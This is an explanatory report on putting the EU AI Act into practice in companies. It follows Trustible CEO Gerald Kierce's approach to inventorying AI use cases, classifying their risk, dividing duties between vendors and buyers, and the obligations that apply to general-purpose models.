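# Gerald Kierce on putting the EU AI Act into practice in companies

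## Who Gerald Kierce is and what the AI Act asks of companies

Gerald Kierce is the co-founder and chief executive of Trustible, a software company in Arlington, Virginia. Trustible sells large firms a platform for recording the AI they use, assessing its risks and checking it against the rules that apply. The most important of those rules for this report is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force in August 2024, and EU lawmakers amended it in July 2026.

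Before Trustible, Kierce worked at FiscalNote, which sells data and analysis on legislation and public policy. At its launch, Trustible (2023) described him and his co-founder, Andrew Gamino-Cheong, as early FiscalNote employees and executives who had spent nearly a decade applying AI to policy. Gamino-Cheong, Trustible's chief technology officer, spent seven and a half years at FiscalNote and helped build its search infrastructure and a machine-learning platform, according to BBB National Programs' short biography, *Andrew Gamino-Cheong*.

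The two men launched Trustible publicly on 19 April 2023, with $1.6 million from investors led by Harlem Capital. The AI Act was still a draft, almost fourteen months from adoption, but Trustible listed it among the laws its product would help customers comply with, alongside the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. The head of Citibeats, an early customer, also mentioned adhering to the Act in his endorsement. In his own quoted remark, Kierce named no law and said more generally that he wanted legal and technical teams to "foster transparency, accountability, and trust in their AI systems".

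In June 2025 Trustible raised a second round of $4.6 million, led by Lookout Ventures, with the office of Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, among the investors. By then the company's pitch had changed, and its announcement did not mention the AI Act (Trustible, 2025). Kierce described governance "as a strategic enabler of AI adoption", and the company's main example was a Fortune 500 consumer-goods firm that had doubled its number of AI use cases since buying the software. A use case here is one particular use of an AI system, with its purpose, its users and the people it affects. *Startup Trustible Raises $4.6 Million to Lead in AI Governance*, an article for Arlington's economic development office, quotes Kierce as hoping to prove that innovation and governance "can thrive side by side" (Bedford, 2025). Funding announcements are written to please investors, so they show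 what Kierce thought would sell but are weak evidence that he changed his mind.

Trustible describes its software as having three main parts. A central inventory lists the systems a firm builds or buys, along with the models and vendors behind them. Workflows turn regulations and internal policies into assessments and approval steps, and guidance inside the application suggests likely risks and what to do about them. Trustible said 38% of its customers were in the Fortune 500 and over 87% had global operations, which helps explain why a small American company is so interested in European law.

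Kierce sells a product for the problem he describes. The 2025 announcement cites a Microsoft study in which 91% of senior executives said their organizations were not prepared to manage the risks of AI, and then presents Trustible as the remedy. His advice may still be good, but he benefits when companies find the Act demanding, which could bias what he and Trustible say about how much work it takes.

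### The risk tiers

The Act applies to "AI systems", which it defines broadly. The *AI Act Compliance Checker Flowchart* (2025) from artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the definition, under which an AI system is a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce an output, such as a prediction, recommendation, decision or piece of content. The definition covers chatbots and statistical models that score loan applicants, but the inference requirement excludes programs that only execute rules written by people.

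How much the law then demands depends mostly on what the system is for. The European Commission's *AI Act* page, from the EU's executive body, sets out four levels of risk:

- **Prohibited practices.** These are uses that EU lawmakers considered a clear threat to people's safety, livelihoods or rights. There are nine of them. One is emotion recognition in the workplace, so an employer may not run software that infers from employees' faces how they feel (the Act makes an exception for medical and safety reasons).
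- **High-risk systems.** The Act allows these only under strict requirements. Software that sorts CVs for a recruiter is an example.
- **Systems with transparency duties.** Here the main obligation is disclosure. A customer-service chatbot has to let people know that they are dealing with a machine, unless that is obvious.
- **Everything else.** A spam filter is a typical case.

A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways, and which one applies affects the dates in the calendar below. The first is that its purpose appears in Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and access to education. The second is that the AI is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates, or is itself such a product, as with AI used in robot-assisted surgery. The tests have exceptions, which the next section covers.

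The *AI Governance EU AI Act Guide* from Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, puts most AI systems in the bottom tier and describes that tier as having no mandatory requirements. That is nearly right, but every provider and deployer has a light legal duty to take measures on AI literacy, meaning its staff's ability to understand and use AI sensibly. This applies even to a company that runs nothing more sensitive than a spam filter. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, softened the duty. Companies originally had to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of literacy, and now have to take measures to support its development.

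The tiers depend on purpose, so the same technology can fall into several of them. A language model that drafts marketing emails is in a low tier, but if the company starts using the same model to rank job applicants, that use is likely to be high-risk. The tiers also overlap, so a chatbot that interviews and scores candidates can be subject to both the high-risk requirements and the duty to disclose that it is a machine. A company that classifies each tool only once, when it is bought, will therefore misclassify some uses.

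### Providers, deployers and general-purpose models

A company's duties also depend on its role. A **provider** develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A **deployer** uses an AI system under its own authority in a professional setting. The software firm that sells the CV-sorting tool is a provider, and the employer that screens applicants with it is a deployer. Other roles include importer, distributor and product manufacturer, and one company can hold more than one role. Most of the heavy requirements for high-risk systems fall on the provider, but a deployer can become a provider in certain circumstances.

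A **general-purpose AI model**, such as a large language model, can do many different tasks, and developers can build it into many products. Companies that supply these models must follow a set of rules separate from the four tiers. Among other things, they have to document the model and publish a summary of what they trained it on. Suppliers of the most capable models have extra duties because of what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model is in this group once its training has used more than 10^25 computing operations.

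Few of Trustible's customers are likely to train such models, but many build on them, and the company built a product feature around this. In the spring of 2024 Trustible rated 21 families of language models on how well their makers' public documentation met the Act's coming disclosure rules. Its staff drew 30 criteria from the legal text. Some were yes-or-no questions, such as whether the maker had published an acceptable-use policy, and others were scored on a four-point scale from "unknown" to "high transparency". They concluded that most models would not comply. Training data was the weakest area. Only two of the models, OLMo and Aya, had a full public dataset and a clear account of how it was prepared, while Claude 3, Gemini 1.5 and Mistral-Large got the lowest marks.

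Trustible added the ratings directly to its paid platform. In the Trustible (2024) press release, Kierce said that the company had always aimed to turn dense technical documents into "actionable business and risk insights". The exercise is typical of the company's work, which is to break the articles of a statute into questions and attach the answers to a customer's list of systems. The model rules were more than a year from applying, and the EU had not settled what counted as sufficient disclosure, so "would not comply" meant that a model had fallen short of Trustible's own reading of the rules. The company acknowledged that its "medium" threshold was an opinion and that the scores were somewhat subjective.

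### Why an American company can be covered, and what it risks

The AI Act also applies to companies based outside the EU. It covers any provider that places an AI system on the EU market, and any provider or deployer whose system's output is used in the EU. Tech Jacks Solutions gives the example of a US company that has sold nothing in Europe but is covered because a customer uses its AI model to serve clients in the EU. Companies may more easily overlook that having employees in the EU can also bring them under the Act. An American firm that uses AI to evaluate staff in its Dublin office is deploying a system in a field that Annex III covers, whatever the employees' citizenship.

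White & Case's *EU AI Act Handbook* (2025) gives the largest fines as €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. This maximum, which vendors like to quote, applies only to prohibited practices. For breaches of most other duties, including those for high-risk systems and transparency, the maximum is €15 million or 3%, and for giving the authorities incorrect information it is €7.5 million or 1%. In the top two bands, the percentage exceeds the fixed sum once turnover passes €500 million. A group with €2 billion in turnover faces a maximum fine of €140 million for a prohibited practice and €60 million for breaching its high-risk duties.

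For small and medium-sized enterprises, the ceiling is instead the lower of the two amounts. For a firm with €20 million in turnover, that reduces the maximum fine from €35 million to €1.4 million. The Digital Omnibus extended this rule to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown the small-business category, but only for the two lower bands, so a small mid-cap that engages in a prohibited practice still faces a fine of up to the higher amount.

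Which authority would impose a fine depends on the case. The Commission alone supervises providers of general-purpose models, through its AI Office. Since the 2026 amendment, the AI Office also supervises most AI systems that a company builds on a model from its own corporate group, and AI inside the very largest online platforms and search engines. In those cases it can add periodic penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day that a company defies an order. The member states' national authorities supervise ordinary businesses that use somebody else's AI.

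### The calendar

The Act takes effect in stages, and in 2026 EU lawmakers postponed the stages that concern high-risk systems. The Commission had proposed the change on 19 November 2025. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament's research service, attributes the proposal to member states' delays in designating supervisory authorities and to the lack of finished technical standards for companies to follow. Parliament adopted its position on 16 June 2026, and the amending regulation entered into force on 27 July, six days before the requirements for Annex III systems would have started to apply.

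The dates now in force come from that regulation and from the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

| What applies | Original date | Date now in force |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Entry into force of the Act | 1 August 2024 | 1 August 2024 |
| First eight prohibitions; AI literacy | 2 February 2025 | 2 February 2025 |
| Duties of providers of general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 2 August 2025 |
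| Transparency duties; Commission's enforcement powers over model providers | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Ninth prohibition (sexual deepfakes without consent, child sexual abuse material) | none | 2 December 2026 |
| High-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

As of December 2026, companies must already comply with all nine prohibitions and with the literacy and transparency duties, all of which can be enforced. The high-risk requirements won't apply to the recruiter's CV-sorting tool for another year. People disagree about whether companies should use that year to prepare or wait.

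Some of the Act's duties have transition periods. Companies that sell systems for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. If the system was on the market before 2 August 2026, they had until 2 December 2026 to do so. The extra time covered only this marking duty. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, points out in its *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* that the chatbot and deepfake disclosure rules were not deferred. Providers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to make those models comply.

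The exemption for older high-risk systems is larger. If a system is on the market before the Act's high-risk rules take effect for it, those rules apply only once its design changes significantly. According to the amendment's preamble, a provider that has lawfully sold one copy can go on selling the same type and model without further certification, as long as the design stays the same. A vendor that brings a CV-sorting tool to market in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged for years, and the employers using it would also benefit from the exemption. It is hard to say how much this helps in practice, because AI vendors revise their products often and any revision might be significant enough to end the exemption. The exemption never covers prohibited practices, and for systems meant for public authorities it ends on 2 August 2030 even if the design hasn't changed. FPF's *EU AI Act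 Implementation Timeline* (2026) lists one later date, 31 December 2030, for AI components of certain large EU-run IT systems.

Lawmakers took machinery out of the Act's direct high-risk requirements and told the Commission to write equivalent requirements into the EU's machinery regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. An industrial company that planned around the 2024 text may now have to look in that regulation for the rules on its AI-equipped machines, while its hiring software stays under the AI Act.

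## How Kierce would have a company find and sort its AI uses

Kierce starts from the view that AI risk "often depends more on the use case than the model", as he put it in CHAI's *Member Spotlight* (2026), an interview with him and Gamino-Cheong for the Coalition for Health AI. He considers recording an internal company call very different in risk from recording a patient's conversation with a doctor. He didn't explain why, but the consultation contains confidential medical information, and a transcription error could end up in the patient's record. The interview was about American hospitals and neither man mentioned the AI Act, so applying the argument to the Act is an inference.

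There is a good case for his view. Language models sometimes hallucinate, producing false statements that sound plausible. According to *Developing a Risk Identification Framework* (2025), a paper on governing general-purpose models, this may be very important when a model summarizes web search results and irrelevant when somebody is brainstorming for a story. A committee that has to rule on the model as a whole can't take account of this difference. If it approves the model, it also approves it for summarizing medical files, and if it refuses, staff lose the harmless uses.

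Kierce also raises the problem of scale. He told CHAI that an organization may have hundreds or thousands of use cases, while a hospital system might have only a handful of people to review them. If four reviewers split 1,000 uses and each review took half a day, the first round would take them 125 working days, or about six months. Kierce proposes combining automation with human expertise, and he calls Trustible a kind of "TurboTax for AI governance", after the American software that takes people through their tax returns question by question.

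Gamino-Cheong said reviews also drag on because governance teams often don't recognize that the privacy and security protections they already have address AI risks. He said that once Trustible helps a customer match protections to risks, a list of twenty worries may shrink to two or three. He gave no data for this, and he was describing the benefits of his own product.

The model still matters. If it tends to leak confidential text, every tool built on it has the same problem. Trustible's practice reflects this, since it rates models on transparency. Kierce discussed those ratings on The Tesoro AI Podcast's *AI Governance and Responsible Innovation* (2024). His claim is about which of the two matters more, and he qualified it with "often".

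### From the inventory to "Year Two"

The work starts with the AI inventory. The OECD's *Trustible AI Governance Platform*, an entry in a catalogue of AI tools, describes it as covering a company's internal and commercial uses of AI. The inventory also lists models, so if one has a fault, the company can find every use affected.

People from different departments then have to rate the uses in the same way. Kierce told CHAI that expertise varies across organizations and that committees from several teams help build a shared understanding. He also wants each organization to define what "trust" means for it, and to weigh a use's intended benefits as carefully as its risks. The company has to keep evidence of all this. The notes to the Tesoro podcast describe a move from principles to accountability, in which organizations must be able to show what they do.

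Ratings go out of date, and Trustible sponsored a conference session on this problem in March 2026, moderated by Gamino-Cheong. IAPP's *AI Governance Year 2* (2026) gives the program. "Year Two" begins once a company has written its policies, built its inventory and completed its first impact assessments. It then has to review high-risk systems periodically, decide how to handle a "substantial modification" and monitor systems after release. The AI Act uses the same terms, and under it a substantial modification can require a high-risk system to repeat its conformity assessment. The program lists these tasks as open questions for the panel, so it does not yet provide a method.

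The agenda is needed because, as Gamino-Cheong told CHAI, companies that deployed AI a year ago may now have to replace or reassess their models, and model makers often disclose little about what changed between versions. A hiring tool could start ranking people differently after an update while its inventory entry stayed the same. That is a good reason to give every entry a named owner who must report changes in the system's purpose, model or users. A record of these changes would also help a company show whether an older high-risk system still qualifies for the exemption that ends when the system's design changes significantly.

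### How the Act decides what is high-risk

Article 6 of the Act contains the legal test for both routes to high-risk status. Jones Day's *Draft EU Guidelines Clarify When AI Systems Are High-Risk* (2026) explains that AI qualifies by the product route only if it is a regulated product or a safety component of one, and EU safety law requires an outside body to check that product (a third-party conformity assessment). If the manufacturer may do the check itself, the AI isn't high-risk by this route.

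Annex III, the other route to high-risk status, covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. The annex lists specific purposes within each area, so AI in an HR department isn't automatically high-risk. A chatbot that tells employees how to book leave, for example, serves none of the listed purposes.

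Article 6(3) exempts some systems with a listed purpose if they pose no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. *High-risk AI systems*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, sets out four situations where this applies. The examples here follow the Act's preamble.

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as detecting duplicate applications.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for instance by polishing the language of a document.
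- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and doesn't replace or influence the human assessment without proper review. A tool that checks whether a teacher has strayed from their usual grading would qualify.
- It does preparatory work for an assessment, such as translating or indexing files.

The exemption does not apply if the system profiles people, as DPO Consulting's *EU AI Act Risk Categories Explained* stresses. Profiling, a term from EU data-protection law, means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, economic situation or behavior. Many tools that score individuals will meet this definition, even if a human carefully reviews the scores.

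A provider that relies on the exemption must explain in writing which condition applies and why the system does no profiling, and register the system in an EU database. Data Protection Report's *Is my use case a high risk AI system* (2026) adds that the 2026 amendment simplifies the registration. Providers that get the assessment wrong risk penalties.

This test is narrower than what Kierce means by risk. In his call-recording example, a tool that only transcribes speech would probably not be high-risk under the Act in either setting, unless it counted as a medical device that needs an outside check. A hospital would still be right to treat the consultation with more care. The legal tier can also be higher than the practical risk. Kierce told CHAI that AI may sometimes carry less risk than the human alternative, but a hiring tool that is fairer than the recruiters it assists is still high-risk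 in law. Good protections don't lower its tier either, though they may help it meet the requirements. A company therefore needs to rate each use twice, once for its own view of the danger and once for the legal tier, and shouldn't derive either rating from the other.

### One model, three uses

Suppose a company builds three tools on the same language model. One answers customers, another searches internal documents, and the last ranks job applicants.

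| Use | Tier | Reason | What could raise the tier |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answering customers | Transparency duties | The chatbot deals directly with people, who have to know that it is a machine | Using the conversations to assess customers' creditworthiness |
| Searching internal documents | Lowest tier, if the tool only finds existing passages | It has no Annex III purpose and generates no content | Writing its own answers (transparency duties) or evaluating employees from their files (high-risk) |
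| Ranking job applicants | High-risk | Annex III covers filtering applications and evaluating candidates | Already high-risk |

The company probably can't claim the exemption by arguing that a recruiter makes the final decision and the ranking is only preparatory. Ranking applicants by how well they would do the job means evaluating personal aspects of each one, which is profiling, and profiling removes the exemption. A tool that only converted CVs to a standard layout would have a much better claim.

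Many document search tools now write a summary instead of returning a list of files, and a system that generates text can fall under the Act's duty to mark synthetic output. So an inventory entry that just reads "document search" doesn't contain enough information to determine the tool's risk tier.

The example mostly supports Kierce. A single approval for the model would have been too strict for the search tool or far too lax for the ranking, and the company could see this only by listing the uses separately.

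### What the Commission's guidelines settle

The Act required the European Commission to publish guidelines on high-risk classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. The Commission missed that deadline, and IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* reports that the delay helped speed the Digital Omnibus through. The Commission published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a software vendor's guide, the Commission said it would adopt the final version by the end of 2026.

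Even the final guidelines won't be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (DLA Piper, 2026). The guidelines will still matter, because national authorities are likely to start from them. Simon, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *AI Act Update*, advise companies to consider revising how they triage and map their AI use cases in light of the draft.

The draft helps clarify some disputed terms. For example, Faegre Drinker's *EU AI Act high risk systems European Commission issues draft guidelines* explains that under the product route, a function that only optimizes or assists isn't automatically a "safety component" if it has no effect on safety. Two other parts of the draft make sorting by use harder.

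One concerns tools with many purposes, such as office assistants. The Act classifies a system by its *intended* purpose, as the provider describes it in instructions, marketing and technical documents. If the provider presents the system as broadly applicable and doesn't exclude high-risk uses, Mayer Brown (2026) reads the Commission's draft guidelines as making the system high-risk. Freshfields is more cautious and writes that the intended purpose "may potentially" include those uses, particularly where they are feasible and reasonably foreseeable. Addleshaw Goddard's *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems* warns that excluding high-risk uses in the terms and conditions isn't enough if the marketing or examples encourage them.

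On Mayer Brown's reading, an assistant sold for any office task could be high-risk even at a customer that uses it only to search documents. The customer's inventory would show a harmless use, but the risk tier would depend on how the vendor markets the assistant. If the vendor has properly excluded hiring and the customer uses the assistant to rank applicants anyway, the customer may take on a provider's duties. An inventory should therefore record both the vendor's stated purpose for the system and how the company uses it.

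The other difficulty is that uses can be linked. Suppose the document-search tool collects everything the company holds on an applicant, a second tool condenses it, and a third produces the ranking. The search and the summary might look like exempt preparatory work if the company rated each alone. Under the draft, an authority would assess linked systems as one if their joint output is meant to materially influence a decision about an individual, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *High risk AI system guidance published* (2026). The draft leaves room to treat components separately where they are genuinely separable. A company that rates each use in its inventory separately could miss these links.

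### Whether companies can sort their uses reliably

In 2023 appliedAI, a German AI initiative, classified 106 AI systems from business functions such as marketing, production and human resources. It rated 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, and could not clearly classify the remaining 40%. The often-repeated figure of up to 58% high-risk is an upper limit, because it adds the unclear cases to the definite ones. It is also a poor guide to how many systems are high-risk today, because the work predates the final law and lawmakers had not yet settled the Article 6(3) exemption in its present form. The 40% is more informative, because it shows that even specialists had trouble sorting the systems.

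Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2025), who all work at Siemens, studied ordinary practitioners in *Self-Service or Not* and used the final text of the Act. They recruited 78 employees of a global company with more than 100,000 staff. They turned the Act's rules into a web questionnaire, which two legal experts checked. The questions covered, in order, whether the Act applied, prohibited practices, the high-risk routes, the exemption and transparency. This is close to the TurboTax idea, although the researchers did not test Trustible's product.

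In the first phase, 11 people each classified a real AI project while at least two researchers watched. The projects included a system that looks for brawls in train camera footage and a tool that highlights legal clauses. Participants struggled with terms such as "AI system" and "safety component". Those whose system had a clear purpose answered more confidently, while those with multi-purpose or unfinished systems often got stuck. Several misclassified their systems at the questions on prohibited practices because they considered possible misuse instead of the intended use. Afterwards, half of those who responded agreed that they had felt confident using the classification tool on their own.

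The other 67 people worked alone while the software logged their clicks. Twenty-one of them reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question about the product route. Answering it requires knowing whether any of some twenty EU laws applies and whether that law requires an outside check. Participants opened definitions and worked examples most often. They rated access to an expert the most helpful form of support, but only six of the 67 clicked to get an expert's contact details.

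Schnitzer and colleagues report misclassifications but no error rate, so a company can't use the study to estimate how often its staff will be wrong. The study covers one industrial firm, which probably made the product route more prominent than it would be at a bank or an insurer. The researchers also collected their data before the Commission published any of its guidance, and more worked examples might improve the results. On the other hand, the employees worked at a large, technology-minded company and used a questionnaire that experts had built with care, so many firms will do worse.

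In Kierce's method, missing a high-risk use is much worse than flagging one that isn't high-risk. Suppose a company has 1,000 uses, 50 of them high-risk, and its questionnaire classifies 90% of each kind correctly. It will flag 45 uses that are high-risk and 95 that aren't. A lawyer can clear the 95 false alarms, at some cost. But the company will have put the five missed uses among those nobody examines closely, and they may stay there until a regulator or a rejected applicant finds them.

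The method can still work if the company treats the questionnaire's answer as provisional. Kierce's formula of automation plus human expertise allows for that, but the Schnitzer study suggests that the expertise can't be optional, since people who are unsure may carry on without asking for help. It would be safer to automatically send a specialist any use that involves an Annex III area, a regulated product or a general-purpose assistant, whatever tier the questionnaire produces. Staff should also write down why they gave each answer, so that a reviewer can find the ratings that need to change when the Commission's final guidelines differ from the draft.

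## Who carries the duties when the AI comes from a vendor

Companies buy or rent much of the AI in their inventories. According to *The “EU First” Tech Agenda* (2025), a newsletter issue from Kierce's company, Trustible, many organizations assume that relying mainly on other firms' models may exempt them from extensive duties over data. Trustible says that deployers often have such duties too. The Trustible team signed the issue, so this is the company's position rather than a quotation from Kierce.

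Others in the field describe a similar problem. IAPP's *The hidden fragility of AI supply chains* calls vendor risk a common blind spot and says procurement teams rely on contract language and existing relationships with big suppliers. IBM's *Who is accountable for responsible AI?* quotes a warning from the research firm Gartner that most software and cloud contracts "lack explicit commitments that make them accountable for providing responsible AI". However, IBM and Trustible both sell governance software, and Trustible gives no figure for how many firms make the mistake.

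Trustible advises companies to distinguish six kinds of data: the data that pre-trained the model, the data that fine-tuned it, the documents a tool looks up as it works, the inputs, the outputs and the users' feedback. In a bought hiring tool, the model's maker and the vendor usually control the first two. The employer supplies the CVs, holds the rankings and creates feedback whenever a recruiter overrules the tool. The distinction is useful because the Act divides duties in roughly the same way.

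### The vendor's duties and the buyer's

The requirements for hiring tools apply from December 2027. The table compares the main duties in the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). Article 26 covers duties of deployers.

| Matter | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before use | Assesses the system's conformity with the Act, adds the CE mark and registers it | Checks that it can follow the provider's instructions |
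| Data | Governs the training and test data | Ensures that input data is relevant and representative, as far as it controls that data |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns people with the competence and authority to do so |
| Logs | Builds in automatic logging | Keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| Problems in use | Monitors the system after sale, corrects faults and reports serious incidents | Monitors the system, reports risks and serious incidents, and suspends use if the system may be dangerous |
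| People affected | Supplies instructions that explain the system's limits | Tells applicants that it uses the system, and tells workers before using one on them |

The provider's duties cost far more than the deployer's. The maker of a hiring tool can do the conformity assessment without an outside body, but it still needs the tests and documents to support the result. A vendor couldn't carry out most of the deployer's duties for it. For example, a software firm can't decide which recruiter at a customer's office has the authority to overrule a ranking. The maximum fine for breaching these duties is the same for providers and deployers.

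A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI* also lists a fundamental-rights impact assessment among the deployer's duties, but Article 27 requires one only from public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and firms that use AI to score people's credit or to assess risk and set prices for life and health insurance. Before first use, these deployers must write down how and how often they will use the system, whom it will affect, what harm it could do to those people, who will oversee it and what they will do if harm occurs. They then notify the national authority of the results. A public hospital that uses AI to rank nursing applicants has to do this, but a private furniture maker with the same tool doesn't. Data-protection law may still require the furniture maker to do a similar assessment.

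Rejected applicants can also ask the employer for an explanation. Under Article 86, when a deployer bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly harms someone, that person has a right to have the deployer explain what part the system played. An employer that knows little about the tool will struggle to do this.

### How a buyer turns into a provider

Article 25, which activeMind.legal's *Article 25* reproduces, lists three acts that make a deployer, importer or other third party the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties:

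- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market;
- substantially modifying such a system, if it remains high-risk afterwards;
- changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, such as a general office assistant, so that it becomes high-risk.

In *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act*, Endal, Vcric and colleagues (2025) explain that a change is a substantial modification only if the original provider did not foresee it in its conformity assessment and it affects either the system's compliance or its intended purpose. The five writers, who work in legal compliance, consider the definition vague.

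The original vendor then stops being the provider of that system. It still has to cooperate closely with the new provider and hand over the necessary information, as Blue Note Logic's *Responsibilities along the AI value chain* sets out. But it doesn't have to hand over its documentation if it had clearly prohibited turning its system into a high-risk one. A company that ignores such a ban could have a provider's duties but no right to the documentation it needs to meet them.

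Suppose a recruitment agency buys a tool that ranks job applicants and uses it as sold, under the vendor's name and for the vendor's stated purpose. The agency is a deployer, and the vendor is the provider.

Now the agency puts its own brand on the tool and licenses it to clients. That makes the agency the provider and its clients deployers. Article 25 allows a contract under which the vendor continues to do the testing and paperwork. However, Stephenson Harwood's *The roles of the provider and deployer in AI systems and models* (2024) points out that a company's role always depends on the facts, and that a contract alone can't allocate it. The agency would be wise to assume that an authority will contact it first.

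Finally, the agency drops the vendor and builds its own ranking tool on a language model rented from a large AI company. The agency is then a provider from the start, not through Article 25, because it developed the system and put it into service under its own name. It is a provider even if only its own recruiters use the tool, and in that case it is also the deployer. The AI company remains the provider of the model. The agency could end up in much the same position by accident if a recruiter used a general AI office assistant to rank CVs.

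Many companies that build on another company's model can avoid these duties by excluding high-risk uses. Endal and colleagues describe an IT firm that sells a chatbot platform under its own brand, using OpenAI's GPT-4 with custom prompts and document search. The firm excludes high-risk uses through its policy and technical measures. It concluded that it was not the provider of a high-risk system or of a model. It had worried about getting documentation from OpenAI, but found it didn't need any for compliance.

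Unique AI, a Swiss company whose software agents help banks with research and customer checks, went further and, based on a legal opinion, regards itself as a distributor in its most common arrangement with clients. That seems generous, because adding its own functions to other firms' models and offering the result as a platform looks a lot like developing a system. The label matters little as long as Unique AI excludes high-risk uses, but it would matter much more if a bank started scoring borrowers on the platform.

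Supply chains can also be longer than in the agency's case. Teichmann's *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* distinguishes model providers, fine-tuners, integrators and deployers, and a single hiring tool could involve all four. CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) warns that real chains are often far more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles. Article 25(4) addresses part of this problem by requiring the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its components to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. The employer at the end of the chain isn't a party to that agreement.

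### The model underneath

Providers of general-purpose models have had their own duties since August 2025. They must draw up technical documentation, which the authorities can request, and give information about the model to companies that build systems on it. They also need a copyright policy and must publish a summary of the training content, as the European Commission explains in its FAQ. Skadden's *EU's General-Purpose AI Obligations Are Now in Force, With New Guidance* (2025) summarizes the rough test in the Commission's July 2025 guidance, under which a model counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate text, audio, images or video.

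Trustible wrote in 2024 that open-source models were "technically exempt" from these requirements, which overstates the exemption. Their providers can skip the technical documentation and the information for builders, but they still need the copyright policy and the training summary. Providers of open-source models that pose systemic risk get no exemption.

The provider of a model with systemic risk (presumed when training takes more than 10^25 operations) must also notify the Commission, evaluate the model (including by trying to make it misbehave), reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and attack. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Office Clarifies Key Obligations for AI Models* adds that providers should estimate the total computation used for training before the main training run starts. They can base the estimate on chip use or on the model's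 design.

Providers can voluntarily follow the Code of Practice, published on 10 July 2025, to show that they meet these duties. Its chapters cover transparency, copyright, and, for models with systemic risk, safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral committed to it, but Meta refused. *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (Kroet, 2025) quotes Meta's global affairs chief, Joel Kaplan, as saying that "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI". The Act still applies to Meta's models. The Code itself states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance, as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published*.

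In its 2024 ratings, Trustible acknowledged that model makers might share more in confidence, but it found no public form, contact or procedure for asking. The Code filled this gap for companies that build on these models. Its signatories commit to publishing contact details for such requests and to answering them within 14 days, unless circumstances are exceptional.

Public disclosure is still very uneven. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave IBM 95 points out of 100, and xAI and Midjourney 14 each. The large American developers were mostly in between, and the accompanying paper, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), suggests that they want to avoid very low rankings but have little incentive to be highly transparent. The index also weakens a 2024 finding by Trustible, which gave every model with downloadable weights at least a "medium" for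 overall transparency. DeepSeek and Alibaba both release their weights but scored 32 and 26 in the index. The two exercises used different criteria and rated different companies, but a buyer can't take open weights as a sign of good documentation.

The Commission does not appear to have fined any model provider in the four months since its enforcement powers took effect. This is weak evidence of inactivity, because the Commission can begin by requesting documents or evaluating a model without announcing either step. Older models also have until August 2027 to comply. Mayer Brown (2025) notes that their providers won't have to retrain them, and may omit information from the training summary if it is unavailable or disproportionately hard to retrieve, provided they disclose and justify the gaps. Some buyers will therefore never learn what went into the model they use.

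### Fine-tuning and the one-third threshold

Many companies fine-tune a rented or downloaded model, which means training it further on their own examples. This can turn an ordinary user into the provider of a general-purpose model, but only if the fine-tuning takes an enormous amount of computing. Human x AI Europe, which organizes a conference, promotes the subject as a "compliance trap".

Under the Commission's July 2025 guidance, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. Clifford Chance's *GPAI Guidelines Insights* (2025) shows this threshold as the point where "Model A" becomes a new "Model B".

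A common approximation puts training at six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are the word fragments that a model reads. Take a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens:

- Original training: 6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10^24 operations.
- One third of that: 2.1 × 10^24.
- Fine-tuning on 100,000 job applications of 1,000 tokens each, with three passes through the data: 6 × 70 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^20.

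The fine-tuning run is about 17,000 times too small to reach the threshold. To reach it in a single pass through the training text, the company would need 5 trillion tokens, which is 50,000 times as much text as its 100,000 applications contain.

If a company can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, the guidance sets the threshold at a third of 10^25 for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 for any other. Even the lower threshold, 3.3 × 10^22, is over 250 times the size of the run above. The Commission expects few companies to exceed the threshold. According to Mayer Brown, those that do have to document only their own modification.

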